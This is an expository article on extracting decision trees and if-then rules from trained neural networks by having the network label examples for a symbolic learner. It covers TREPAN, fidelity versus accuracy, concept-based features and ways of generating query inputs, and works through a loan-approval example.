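# Extracting rules from a trained neural network by using it to label examples for a symbolic learner

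## What it means to learn a trained network's function

Rule extraction is the task of describing, in a form people can read, what a trained neural network computes. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Networks often predict well, but their weights are nearly unreadable because there are so many and the effect of one usually depends on the others. One family of extraction methods therefore ignores the weights and instead runs inputs through the network, records the outputs, and passes the pairs to a symbolic learner, a second learning program that produces a model people can follow. This extracted model may be a decision tree, a set of if-then rules or a finite automaton (a machine with a limited number of states that reads its input one symbol at a time).

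*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives the usual reasons for wanting a comprehensible model of a network. Doctors who rely on a network for diagnosis need to know how it arrives at its decisions, and scientists may want to see a relationship in the data that the network has learned and they have missed. Extraction can be useful on the problems where networks predict better than trees or rules trained on the same data, although it is simpler to train a readable model directly on that data.

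### Networks, rules and trees

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Craven's thesis contains one small enough to work by hand, a network with five yes-or-no inputs and a single output. Let the inputs stand for facts about a loan applicant, and let the output be a prediction that the applicant will repay. A steady income then has weight 6, owning a home 4, having repaid an earlier loan 4, having a phone contract 0, and being in debt −4. The network adds up the weights of the facts that hold, subtracts 9, and predicts repayment if the total is above zero:

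6x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃ + 0x₄ − 4x₅ − 9 > 0

where each x is 1 if the fact holds and 0 if it does not. Larger networks repeat this sum in many intermediate "hidden" units. Each hidden unit passes its total through a smooth curve and sends the result on to the next layer, and a final decision procedure turns the last numbers into a class, for instance by picking the largest.

An if-then rule states conditions on the inputs that guarantee a class. One such rule for this network is "if the applicant has a steady income, owns a home and has no debts, predict repayment". The three conditions give 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, which is above zero, and the two remaining facts can only raise the total or leave it unchanged. Without the condition about debts, the total can fall to −3, so the shorter rule is false. Craven lists three such rules, which together describe the network exactly. It predicts repayment for applicants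 who have a steady income and meet at least two of these conditions: they own a home, have repaid an earlier loan, or have no debts.

A decision tree arranges such conditions as a sequence of tests. Each internal node tests the input and sends it down one of several branches, and each leaf at the bottom assigns the input a class. Every path from the top to a leaf is an if-then rule.

Programs that learn trees, of which C4.5 is among the best known, work from the top down. They start with all the labelled examples in one group and look for the test that best sorts the classes apart. To compare tests they need a measure of how mixed a group is, its impurity. C4.5 uses the information measure

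info(S) = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of the group S that belongs to class j. The measure is 0 when every example has the same class and 1 when two classes split the group evenly. The gain of a test is the impurity before the split minus the average impurity of the resulting groups, weighted by their sizes.

Five yes-or-no facts allow 2⁵ = 32 different applicants. The network predicts repayment for 8 of them, which gives an impurity of 0.811. The five possible first tests compare as follows:

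| Test | Repayment predicted, if yes | Repayment predicted, if no | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 8 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0.311 |
| Owns a home | 6 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 0.062 |
| Repaid an earlier loan | 6 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 0.062 |
| Phone contract | 4 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 0 |
| In debt | 2 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 0.062 |

The learner first splits on steady income. The network makes the same prediction for all 16 applicants without one, so that branch ends in a leaf and the learner next splits the other 16. Home ownership, earlier loan and debt tie for the best split. Suppose the learner chooses home ownership. The network predicts repayment for 6 of the 8 homeowners and 2 of the 8 others. If the learner stops there and labels each leaf by majority, the tree has two internal nodes and predicts repayment for anyone with a steady income and a home. If it continues until every leaf is pure, the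 tree has six internal nodes and reproduces the network's predictions without error.

### From searching for rules to learning them

Once the 32 labels existed, the learner no longer needed the weights. Craven and Shavlik (1994) built a general method on this fact in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*. They presented rule extraction "not as a search problem, but instead as a learning problem". The function a learner is meant to reproduce is called the target concept. It is usually some regularity in the world, such as which borrowers repay, but here it is the network's own function, so the network can supply any number of examples. The 1994 method learns rules this way. A year later, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik described TREPAN, an algorithm that does the same for trees.

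The search they wanted to replace tested candidate rules against the network one by one. A rule can require a yes-or-no feature to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out, so n features give 3ⁿ candidates. That is 243 for the loan network and about 3.5 billion for a network with 20 features. Craven recounts that Saito and Nakano's 1988 method, one of the earliest, kept the search manageable by capping the number of conditions in a rule. With 50 features, a cap of three conditions leaves 161,801 candidates and a cap of five leaves about 72 million, but the search still cannot find any rule that needs six.

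One advantage of search over learning is that some search methods could prove their rules matched the network. Gallant's method, for example, fixed the inputs named in a candidate rule, let the others take any of their possible values, and worked out the range of outputs that could result. It accepted the rule only if every output in that range agreed with it. A tree fitted to a sample of the network's answers comes with no such proof, so researchers have to estimate afterwards how closely it matches the network on other inputs.

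Other researchers instead used decompositional methods, which examine the network's weights and hidden units. These methods find rules for each unit in terms of the units that feed it, then combine them into rules from input to output. Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, did this by matching each unit's weights to templates that correspond to symbolic expressions. The sign of a weight shows which way an input can push a unit, so only one form of each condition is worth considering, which reduces the number of candidates from 3ⁿ to 2ⁿ. But the usual decompositional methods treat every unit as either on or off, and Craven objects that units in trained networks often use the values in between. Networks also tend to spread one meaningful feature over many hidden units, so a rule about a single unit may be correct but meaningless to the reader.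 The rule sets also grow with the size of the network, even when the function it computes gets no more complicated.

A pedagogical method, by contrast, uses only the network's inputs and outputs. Both terms belong to the taxonomy of Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, which also sorts methods by the form and quality of their rules, the computation they require and the demands they place on the network's training. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, still use this division in their review of 89 papers, along with the label "eclectic" for methods that examine the units but write their rules directly from input to output. A pedagogical method need not use learning. Saito and Nakano's search, for example, also tested its candidates by running inputs through the network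 and reading the outputs. Learning can arrive at a description without listing the candidates, and because it needs only a model's outputs, it works just as well on models that are not neural networks.

### How this differs from learning from data

The terms for learning by asking questions come from *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988). An oracle answers a learner's questions, and in rule extraction the oracle is the trained network. In a membership query, the learner gives the oracle one input and receives the network's output for it. In Angluin's poker example, the concept is "the first hand beats the second", and a membership query is a pair of hands. For a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, the answer is no. When the oracle is a network, the answer can be any class, not only yes or no.

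An ordinary learner has a fixed set of examples because labels are hard to get. A label may require a biopsy, or years of waiting to see whether a borrower repays a loan. The shortage is especially serious for decision-tree learners, since every split divides the remaining examples. After ten even splits, a thousand examples leave about one on each branch, which is too few to choose another test. With the trained network as an oracle, the learner can generate more inputs that reach such a branch and have the network label them, which takes little computing time.

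The meaning of a correct label changes too, because the aim is to describe the network. If the network predicts repayment for an applicant who will default, "repayment" is the correct label, and an extracted model that outputs "default" has made a mistake. This makes the learner's job easier in one respect, because a network with fixed weights and no random component always gives identical files the same label, whereas borrowers with identical files can behave differently.

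Finally, the learner can choose its queries, so it can ask about cases where the current tree is undecided instead of relying on the examples in the data. However, it must construct a complete example for each query, a difficulty Angluin noted with human experts in mind. To get an expert's opinion on some feature of a tumour, a program would have to produce a complete simulated X-ray that shows it.

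Although the network can label any input, the learner can query every input only when there are few enough of them, as in the loan example. Twenty yes-or-no features give about a million inputs, which is feasible. Querying every combination of 50 such features would take about 36 years at a million answers a second, and measurements such as age or blood pressure multiply the possibilities far beyond that. Choosing queries cleverly does not remove the difficulty in general. Angluin considers a concept that contains exactly one of the 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits and shows that, in the worst case, a learner needs 2ⁿ − 1 membership queries to identify the string. A network could in principle behave like that, giving one answer for a single input and the opposite answer for all others. Extraction from a sample therefore assumes that the network's function is regular enough for its answers on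 some inputs to be a guide to the rest.

### Fidelity and accuracy

An extracted model can be judged by its fidelity and its accuracy. Fidelity is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the extracted model and the network agree. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model gives the true answer. The table below shows both measures for the two-node loan tree, which predicts repayment for anyone with a steady income and a home. The ten applicants and their outcomes are invented, and the table omits the phone contract, which affects neither model.

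| Applicant | Income | Home | Earlier loan repaid | In debt | Network | Tree | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | repay | repay | repaid |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | no | repay | repay | repaid |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | repay | repay | defaulted |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | no | default | default | defaulted |
| 5 | no | no | yes | no | default | default | defaulted |
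| 6 | no | yes | no | no | default | default | repaid |
| 7 | yes | no | no | yes | default | default | defaulted |
| 8 | yes | no | yes | no | repay | default | defaulted |
| 9 | no | no | no | yes | default | default | defaulted |
| 10 | yes | yes | no | yes | default | repay | defaulted |

The tree and the network differ on applicants 8 and 10, so the tree's fidelity is 80%. Its accuracy is 70%, because it is wrong about applicants 3, 6 and 10. The network makes the same errors on 3 and 6, so these count as matches when measuring fidelity. The tree is right about applicant 8, but this lowers its fidelity because the network is wrong there. The network's accuracy is also 70% even though the two models are different functions, so equal accuracy is not evidence of a good match.

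Fidelity also depends on the input distribution, meaning the probability of each input, so the distribution has to be stated. The same tree has a fidelity of 87.5% if all 32 possible applicants are equally likely, but 75% if only applicants with a steady income apply.

The gap between the two measures can be large on real data. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear model to the network's outputs. Both measures used R², the share of variation that a model accounts for, where 1 is perfect. The linear model matched the network with an R² of 0.92 but predicted the true costs with an R² of only 0.67. A linear model trained directly on the costs reached 0.78, and the network reached 0.87. The directly trained linear model's advantage over the one fitted to the network is unsurprising, because least-squares regression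 on the true costs finds the best linear fit to the training data, and a linear model fitted to the network's outputs can at most equal it on that data.

Imitating a network has more room to improve trees and rule sets, because their learners are greedy or heuristic and can fit noise in a small sample. On the problems where Craven found networks more accurate than conventionally trained trees, the trees extracted from those networks were also more accurate than the conventional ones. *NeuroRule* (2026), which evolves rule sets to imitate a network, reports that fitting the network's answers instead of the original labels can improve predictions, because the rules are less likely to fit noise in the data. Imitation can therefore produce a better predictor, but only measuring its accuracy, not its fidelity, will show whether it has.

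### Surrogates today

By 1999 Craven and Shavlik (1999), in *Rule Extraction*, were complaining that nearly a decade of active research had made less of an impact than it should have. The idea has since become commonplace under another name. A surrogate model, in the definition that *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) adopts, is an interpretable prediction model that approximates a complex one, and researchers now fit surrogates to forests of decision trees as readily as to networks. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the task as a single objective: among the readable models g of some chosen kind, find the one that minimises

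L(g, h) + λR(g)

where h is the complex model, L measures how far g departs from it, R measures how complicated g is, and λ sets how much fidelity one will give up for simplicity.

Most surrogates are what Vidal and Ferry call empirical, meaning that they aim to agree with the original on a finite set of inputs. The survey lists TREPAN as an early example. A faithful surrogate has to agree everywhere, or everywhere within some region of interest. An existing algorithm finds the smallest single tree with exactly the same function as a forest or similar collection of trees, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Even deciding whether a given tree matches a given forest everywhere is NP-hard. The survey also repeats the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's warning that an approximate surrogate adds another layer of opacity and possible error to the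 model it is supposed to clarify. For example, someone could wrongly conclude from the two-node loan tree that the network ignores debt, even though the tree describes the network correctly for seven applicants in eight.

### The procedure

In practice, learning a network's function comes down to five steps.

1. Choose the target and the features. The target may be the network's final class, its numerical score or one class against all the others. The features are the terms in which the extracted model will state its tests, and they need not be the network's own inputs.
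2. Generate inputs. They can come from existing data, or a program can make new ones, which are then known as query instances. Either way the choice fixes the input distribution on which the learner will try to match the network.
3. Label them by running each through the network and recording the output. Any true labels that came with the data play no part in this step.
4. Fit the symbolic learner to the labelled inputs, usually with a limit on the size of the result.
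5. Check the result on fresh inputs, for fidelity and, where the true answers are known, for accuracy. The ideal check would be what Angluin named an equivalence query: the question whether a proposed model agrees with the network everywhere, answered by yes or by an input on which they differ. Running the network on single inputs cannot settle that question when there are too many to try, so a random sample has to stand in for it. Any disagreement that the sample turns up can go back to the learner as a new example.

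## Deciding what to describe and in which features

The choices of target and features come before any query and limit what a reader can learn from the result. A tree can match the chosen output closely and still leave out what the reader wanted to know. A tree that tests the brightness of single pixels is also of little use.

### The class or the probability

The usual target concept is the class that the network predicts, but the number behind the class can serve as well. In the loan network that number is the weighted total minus 9. Suppose the network turns this total t into a probability of repayment with the logistic curve 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), as many classifiers do, and predicts repayment when the probability is above one half. Its classes stay exactly as they were. Four applicants compare as follows:

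| Applicant | Total | Probability of repayment | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, home, earlier loan repaid, no debts | 5 | 99.3% | repay |
| Income, home, no earlier loan, no debts | 1 | 73.1% | repay |
| No income, home, earlier loan repaid, no debts | −1 | 26.9% | default |
| No income, no home, no earlier loan, in debt | −13 | 0.0002% | default |

With the class as the target, all 16 applicants without a steady income end up in one leaf. The tree doesn't show that a home or an earlier loan makes any difference to them, although their probabilities in the table range from almost zero to 27%. If the lender lowered the threshold to 25%, the network would approve the third applicant, but the tree extracted from the old classes would still reject that person. A tree fitted to the probabilities would still be usable.

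An exact tree for the class has six internal nodes, but one for the total or the probability needs 15. The total depends on four facts, each of which changes it whatever the others are, so the tree has to test all four on every path. A smaller tree must put applicants with different values into the same leaf and give their average. Which applicants it groups depends on the scale. The last two applicants in the table are 12 apart in total but 27 percentage points apart in probability, while the middle two are 2 apart in total and 46 percentage points apart in probability. A learner that minimises squared error will therefore put most of its splits near the threshold if it is fitted to the probabilities, but not if it is fitted to the totals.

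Numerical targets require a regression tree, whose leaves hold numbers or formulas instead of classes. TREPAN cannot build regression trees, which Craven listed among its main limitations and proposed to address in future work. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) describes a tree extractor that can handle both class and numerical targets.

### A number cut into classes

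A learner that only handles classes can describe a numerical output if someone first divides the output into ranges. Craven did this with a network that Andreas Weigend and colleagues had trained to forecast the exchange rate between the US dollar and the German mark. They hadn't planned to extract rules from it, which made it a more realistic test than a network built for that purpose. The network had three numerical outputs: the next day's return, scaled by recent variability; the number of days until the rate would change direction; and the return up to that point. Craven described only the first, and reduced it to whether the rate would go up or down.

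The extracted tree has five internal nodes. The first is an m-of-n test, which passes when at least m of n listed conditions hold, in this case five of ten. The tree agreed with the network on only about 80% of the 216 days set aside for testing. The first node alone reached that level, and further nodes hardly improved agreement.

Craven then simulated trading on the predictions, with a small charge for each change of position. The profits from following the tree were close to those from following the network, which is surprising because the two models disagree one day in five. Craven explains that the network's predicted returns cluster around zero, so the output crosses the line between "up" and "down" many times. Reducing the returns to these two classes therefore produced a less smooth target than the returns themselves. The tree could not follow all the crossings, but it did well where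 the network predicted a large movement.

The tree was also nearly as accurate as the network:

| Model | Days predicted correctly | Internal nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 61.6% | – |
| TREPAN tree | 60.6% | 5 |
| ID2-of-3+, a tree learner with m-of-n tests | 59.3% | 78 |
| C4.5 | 52.8% | 103 |
| Same direction as the day before | 52.8% | – |

The tree may have beaten C4.5 because the network had already discarded 49 of the 69 available features during training. To test this, Craven gave the conventional learners only the remaining 20. C4.5 improved to 54.6% and ID2-of-3+ fell to 57.4%, so the choice of features does not seem to explain the gap. But 216 days is a small sample, and none of these differences is statistically significant at the 5% level. *Understanding Time-Series Networks*, Craven and Shavlik's article on the same network, says in its abstract that conventional trees "do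 not match the accuracy" of the extracted one, a stronger claim than the thesis figures support.

### A controller's action

Craven's second borrowed network controlled elevators. Robert Crites and Andrew Barto had trained it for 60,000 simulated hours in a ten-storey building with four cars, and it outperformed the best hand-designed control methods. As a car travels, the network rates two actions, stopping at the next floor and continuing. Each rating is an estimate of

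−∫₀^∞ e^(−βτ) r(τ) dτ

where r(τ) is the sum of the squared waiting times of the passengers in the building at time τ, and β sets how quickly later waits lose importance. The car takes the action with the better rating. Craven made this action the target concept and left the ratings themselves out of the description.

The network receives the state of the building as 31 features, encoded in 47 input units. They include how long ago someone pressed each hall button, where the car is and which way it is heading, and where the other cars are. Craven ran the network for 30 simulated hours with passengers travelling only downwards and recorded 16,623 state-action pairs. TREPAN produced a tree from these with 4 internal nodes and 14 feature references, counting every condition in its tests. Only one of the five leaves is labelled "stop". A car on its way up to any floor from the second to the ninth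 always continues.

Craven measured fidelity on fresh 30-hour runs under three traffic patterns:

| Traffic | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Down only | 89.4% |
| Down and up | 90.8% |
| Down, with twice as much up traffic | 91.9% |

The tree therefore did no worse under conditions that were not used to build it. To see where it failed, Craven plotted the network's two ratings for a random sample of states from the down-only run. The disagreements clustered tightly around the line where both ratings are equal. When the network rated one action clearly higher, the tree nearly always chose it too. By the network's estimates, then, most of the disagreements were over decisions that made little difference to waiting times. A fidelity score based on the action alone counts these disagreements as heavily as any other error.

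Craven suggested adding a third class, "either", for states in which the network has no strong preference. Someone would have to choose and defend a threshold for the difference between the two ratings. With a threshold of 0.02, ratings of 0.21 and 0.20 would count as "either", but ratings of 0.35 and 0.15 would not. The tree could then separate the controller's firm decisions from those in which the ratings are nearly equal.

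Labeling near ties as "either" suits elevator control better than lending. When two elevator actions score almost equally, little depends on the choice, but a loan applicant with a 51% probability of repayment gets the loan and one with 49% does not. A description that labeled both applicants "either" would omit the decisions that people are most likely to dispute.

### A single hidden unit

If the network's internals are accessible, the target concept can also be the activity of one hidden unit. The extracted model then describes which inputs activate the unit, but not how the unit affects the network's output. A unit can respond to something recognisable and still have almost no influence on that output.

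Describing a network unit by unit makes most sense for knowledge-based networks, whose designers set the initial connections and weights from a list of known rules, so that many units start out with a meaning. Craven thought this might give better results than treating such networks as a whole, but added that training often leaves much of their structure as opaque as any other network's. Since ordinary networks tend to spread a feature over many units, the concept methods described below look for it in a whole layer.

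### The network's own inputs

By default, the tests use the features that the network receives as input. The network can then label any combination of feature values that the learner queries.

The default can also reveal an unexpected dependence. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree from a controller that balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The tree tested the cart's position, although in principle the correct push does not depend on it. They suggest this happened because the simulation always began from a similar position, which made position and velocity highly correlated, so the controller could use either. The controller might therefore fail if the cart started somewhere else. The tree could not have revealed this dependence if they had left position out of the features as irrelevant.

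Raw inputs are a poor choice when a single value means little to the reader. The exchange-rate tree is a mild case. One of its conditions is that "Dem future[5]" exceeds −1.38, and in the key Craven describes this quantity only as a function of German mark futures. The tree is readable in form, but only someone who knows how Weigend's group computed the quantity can interpret the condition.

The problem is much worse with images. A picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 inputs, and the same pixel can be white in a picture of a square and in a picture of a circle. If the square moves a little, tests on individual pixels give different results, even though the network still classifies the picture as a square. A decision tree over pixels would have to describe the shape again for every position.

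A different difficulty comes from one-hot codes, which replace a category that has k values with k yes-or-no inputs, of which exactly one is 1. Programmers usually use them because a network cannot take in a word such as "red" directly. In one of Craven's tasks, the network predicts how to stress a letter in an English word from a window of seven letters. Each place holds one of 26 letters or a blank, so a one-hot code turns 7 features into 189 inputs. A tree over those inputs needs a separate test for each value of the third letter, whereas a tree over the original features can test at once whether it is any of a, e, i or o, as Craven's does.

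Querying the network through its 189 inputs would also be awkward, because a program that set each one independently would often put two letters in one place or none. If all 27 values were equally common, only about one generated input in a thousand would have exactly one value in each of the seven places. The learner can avoid this problem by working with the original categories and translating them into the network's code only when it makes a query.

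### Ranges instead of measurements

Some symbolic learners accept only categories, so users have to bin each measurement into ranges. Bastani and colleagues had to do this to compare their trees with rule lists (chains of if-then-else rules) and decision sets (unordered collections of rules). On the cart-pole problem, binning turned 4 inputs into 28. The trees matched the controller far better than the rule lists or decision sets did. The researchers attribute the large gap to binning, because a learner with 28 inputs is more likely to fit chance patterns in its sample.

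This explanation is plausible, but the comparison changed both the kind of model and the features, so it cannot show how much binning contributed. The controller was also a table of best actions computed over a grid of states, not a neural network. The bins used the same grid, so they should have lost no information about the controller's choices. However, the learners lost the order of the ranges. On the original measurement, one test such as "velocity at most 0.5" separates all the lower ranges from all the higher ones, whereas a learner with a separate yes-or-no input for each range needs several conditions to make the same distinction.

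With a neural network, binning usually does lose information, because the points at which the network's answer changes rarely coincide with the edges of the ranges. It also hides combinations of measurements. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, give the example of a cup of water in a room at temperature T₁ with a heater that adds T₂ degrees. The water is liquid when

0 < T₁ + T₂ < 100

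Separate ranges for T₁ and T₂ divide the possible inputs into rectangles. The edge of the liquid region runs diagonally, so some rectangles contain both liquid and non-liquid cases. A single derived feature, T₁ + T₂, describes the rule exactly.

REASONX lets users query a decision tree, including one extracted from another model, through linear conditions of this kind, even when part of the input is unspecified. For a room at −10 degrees, it answers that the water is liquid if the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. The tool thus gives a higher-level description after extraction, but its answers describe the tree and apply to the original model only as far as the two agree.

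### Concepts that the network never received

For images, the tests can be stated in concepts that people use, such as the colour of a bird's wing, instead of in pixels. These concepts are not inputs to the network, so another program has to compute them. One early approach built a tree directly on the activity of a network's internal filters, but according to *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs* (2019), the nodes of such a tree need not mean anything to a reader. That paper instead trains concept detectors on the network's internal activity and builds the tree on what they detect, without retraining the network. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) describes several related methods, including ACDTE, which fits a shallow tree to concept features and the network's predictions.

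Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020), in *Now You See Me (CME)*, set out the idea most explicitly. They approximate the network f by two functions applied in turn,

f(x) ≈ q(p(x))

where p turns an image x into concept values and q turns the concept values into a class. Their method has four steps:

1. People label a small set of training images with concept values.
2. For each concept, the program trains a detector on every layer of the network and keeps the one with the lowest error.
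3. The detectors assign concept values to all the training images.
4. A decision tree or a logistic regression learns to predict the network's output from those values.

The last step is ordinary learning from the network's labels, but the method as a whole is not pedagogical because the detectors use the network's hidden layers.

The first test of the method used simple computer-generated shapes that vary in six known respects, including shape, size and position. With only 100 concept-labelled images, the extracted models reached a fidelity of 100% for a network that recognised shape and 99.3% for one that recognised combinations of shape and size. The second test used photographs of 200 bird species and 112 yes-or-no concepts, and fidelity was only 74.4%.

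Kazhdan and colleagues conclude that the bird network uses information outside the listed concepts. Their evidence is that a different network, which had to name the species from the concepts alone, was right 75.7% of the time, against 82.7% for the network under study. *Cause and Effect* (2021), which builds similar trees, also treats low fidelity as a sign that concepts are missing. But poor detectors can also lower fidelity. In the bird test, the detectors got at least four concepts wrong on a quarter of the images. With the true concept values instead, a logistic regression named the species correctly 96.4% of the time. The list of concepts was therefore rich enough for the task, and the argument that the network used something else holds only if the comparison network learned the concepts about as well as the photographs allow.

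Even with perfect detectors, the choice of concepts can limit fidelity. If two images have the same concept values but the network puts them in different classes, a model that uses only the concepts must disagree with the network on at least one of them. It does best by choosing the class that the network gives most often for those values. If the network labels 70% of such images "crow" and 30% "raven", no description in those concepts can match it on more than 70% of them.

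A high score can be misleading too, because one description may fit networks that behave differently. Suppose one network recognises ducks by their webbed feet and another by the water around them, and webbed feet and water always appear together in the photographs. A tree that tests only for webbed feet would match both networks perfectly, even though they would disagree about a duck on grass. In the loan example, the learner could test for such a difference by changing one input and running the network again. Here it cannot simply specify "webbed feet, no water", because the network accepts only pictures and someone would first have to find or make a suitable one.

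*OCCAM* (2026) makes such pictures by editing images. For each image and concept, it stores a score for the concept's contribution to the prediction, with the edited image as evidence. It then combines these scores over the whole data set to derive relations between concepts and classes. The scores are stronger evidence of a relation than a concept and a class occurring together, provided the edit changes nothing else that the network responds to.

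### Features from an ontology

Even when the inputs already have names, the designer can steer the learner towards the ones that readers find easier to understand. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues, in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations* (2021), do this with an ontology, a formal list of concepts and the relations between them, such as that a loan applicant is a person. Their algorithm, introduced in *Trepan Reloaded* (2019), changes how TREPAN chooses its tests. A review, *Combining Machine Learning and Ontology* (2024), found only two studies that used ontologies to explain models, including the 2021 paper.

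The algorithm first gives each feature X an information content,

IC(X) = 1 − log(number of concepts under X) / log(number of concepts in the ontology)

where the count under X includes X itself. General concepts have many others under them and score near 0, while specific ones score near 1. The learner then multiplies the ordinary gain of a test on X by 1 − IC(X). In the authors' small example, "loan applicant" has an information content of 0.73, so a test on it would keep only 27% of its gain. A feature that is missing from the ontology gets a gain of zero and never appears in the tree.

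On a set of loan applications, the ontology changed the tree considerably. Gender became the first test, partly because it is a more general concept than being married or self-employed. Credit history and education disappeared because the ontology did not contain them. Yet average fidelity fell by only about 0.1 points on the loan data and 1.1 points on a second data set about heart disease. Two trees can thus match the same network almost equally well but raise very different concerns about it. A reader who sees gender at the top of the loan tree may well suspect discrimination, even though the weighting of the features helped put it there.

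Confalonieri and colleagues tested both kinds of tree on 63 volunteers, whom they recruited among students, friends and acquaintances. The participants classified cases with a tree, judged statements about it, and said what a person could do to change a decision:

| Task | Correct, ordinary tree | Correct, ontology tree | Mean time, ordinary tree | Mean time, ontology tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
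| Classify a case | 87% | 94% | 43 s | 24 s |
| Judge a statement | 78% | 90% | 28 s | 21 s |
| Change a decision | 49% | 67% | 117 s | 58 s |

The ontology trees were also slightly simpler in structure, but the advantage remained after the analysis of the first two tasks accounted for this. However, participants' answers were scored against the tree rather than the network. For example, participants had to judge the statement that a woman's level of education can affect the outcome. The right answer is no for any loan tree built with this ontology, because education cannot appear in it, but the network took education as an input and may have used it.

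## Generating inputs for the network to label

The network can label real cases, altered copies of real cases, or new cases drawn from a probability distribution. Generated inputs can cover situations missing from the data, but the further they are from the real data, the more of them will never occur in practice.

### Real cases

The simplest source of inputs is the network's own training data, with the network's answers replacing the true labels. These inputs keep the real correlations between features, so no 25-year-old applicant has 30 years of work experience, and nobody has to build a generator. Researchers still use this approach, and six of the 12 methods that *Interpreting Random Forests* compares fit a tree or a linear model to a forest's predictions for its training data.

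The drawback is that training data is limited. Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fast, Accurate, and Simple Models for Tabular Data via Augmented Distillation* that a small sample does harm twice, first when the original model learns from it and again when the simpler model learns from the same rows. A network may also have memorised some of its training rows, in which case its labels for them are a poor guide to how it would label new ones.

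Unlabelled real cases avoid both problems, because extraction needs only the network's labels. Craven points to molecular biology, where far more DNA has been sequenced than characterised, and to robots, which can record large numbers of sensor readings as they move. A good simulator can also supply inputs, as it did for the elevator controller.

Sometimes the most useful unlabelled cases are the ones awaiting a decision. A bank with 500 new applications could have the network label them and then fit a tree to those labels. Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues (2012) call this oracle coaching. They tested it on 30 data sets, using random forests and groups of neural networks as oracles. The trees and rules predicted the new cases significantly better than ones learned from the training data alone, and combining the new cases with the original training data worked better still.

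An earlier experiment by Johansson, Sonstrod and Lofstrom (2011), in *One Tree to Explain Them All*, produced single trees, most of them compact, that were as accurate as a random forest. However, the learner had fitted the trees to the forest's predictions on the same cases used to measure their accuracy. A bank could use such a tree to explain this week's 500 decisions, but the result doesn't show that the tree will match the forest on next week's applications. *Interpreting Random Forests* uses "oracle coaching" more loosely, for any model fitted to another model's predictions.

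### Altered copies of real rows

When real cases run out, a program can make more by changing the ones it has. Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm (2021), in *Pedagogical Rule Extraction to Learn Interpretable Models*, describe several ways to do this:

- Add random noise to every feature of a row. The noise usually follows a normal curve, whose width the user has to choose.
- Pick a random point in a ball around the row. They set the radius to the average distance from a row to its tenth nearest neighbour.
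- Change only some of the features. A method called MUNGE finds the row's nearest neighbour and gives each feature a fixed chance of changing, here one half. The new value comes from a normal curve centred on the old one, with a width equal to the gap between the two rows divided by a constant, here 5. The changes are therefore small where data is dense and larger where it is sparse.
- Mix two rows. SMOTE, which programmers normally use to make extra examples of a rare class, picks one of a row's nearest neighbours and sets each feature to g·x + (1 − g)·x′, where x and x′ are the two rows' values and g is a fresh random number between 0 and 1.

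These methods all start each new input from a real row, so they keep most of the relations between features. The new inputs also stay close to the data, so they help little on a branch of the tree that few real rows reach.

Fakoor and colleagues generate inputs by changing real rows in controlled steps. They train a model to predict each feature from all the others. Starting from a real row, their program goes through the features in random order and replaces each value with one drawn from the model's prediction, which is called Gibbs sampling. After one round, every feature has a new value that suits the rest of the row. Further rounds give more varied inputs, but errors in the model have more chance to build up.

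### A separate distribution for each feature

TREPAN starts with the relabelled training rows and generates more examples only at nodes that have fewer than a minimum set by the user. If the minimum is 1,000 and 120 training rows reach a node, TREPAN generates 880 query instances there before it chooses a test or a class.

To generate them, it estimates how the values of each feature are distributed. For a category such as type of job, it uses the frequencies in the training data. For a measurement, it uses a kernel density estimate, which places a small normal curve over every observed value and averages the curves:

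f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/(σ√(2π))) exp(−(x − μⱼ)²/(2σ²))

Here μⱼ is the value in training row j, m is the number of rows, and σ, the width of each curve, is 1/√m. With 100 rows the width is 0.1, which is a sensible amount of smoothing for a feature that runs from 0 to 1 but almost none for a salary in dollars, so the features need to be on comparable scales.

Drawing from this estimate amounts to picking a training row at random, taking its value for the feature and adding noise of width σ. TREPAN does this separately for every feature, so an applicant's age may come from one row and their savings from another. Taking all the values from the same row would give the noisy copies described above, which use the same smoothing but, unlike TREPAN's samples, preserve relations between features.

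Suppose that of 100 past applicants, 40 have both a steady income and a home, 40 have neither, 10 have only a steady income and 10 have only a home. Half have a steady income and half have a home, so drawing the two features independently gives each of the four combinations a quarter of the time. Homeowners without a steady income would make up 25% of the generated applicants, compared with 10% of the past applicants.

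TREPAN partly corrects this by re-estimating the distributions as the tree grows. After the tree splits on steady income, 40 of the 50 training rows on the "yes" branch belong to homeowners, so a new estimate from those rows gives the correct figure of 80%. The correction covers only features that the tree has already tested, and each new estimate is less reliable because it uses fewer rows.

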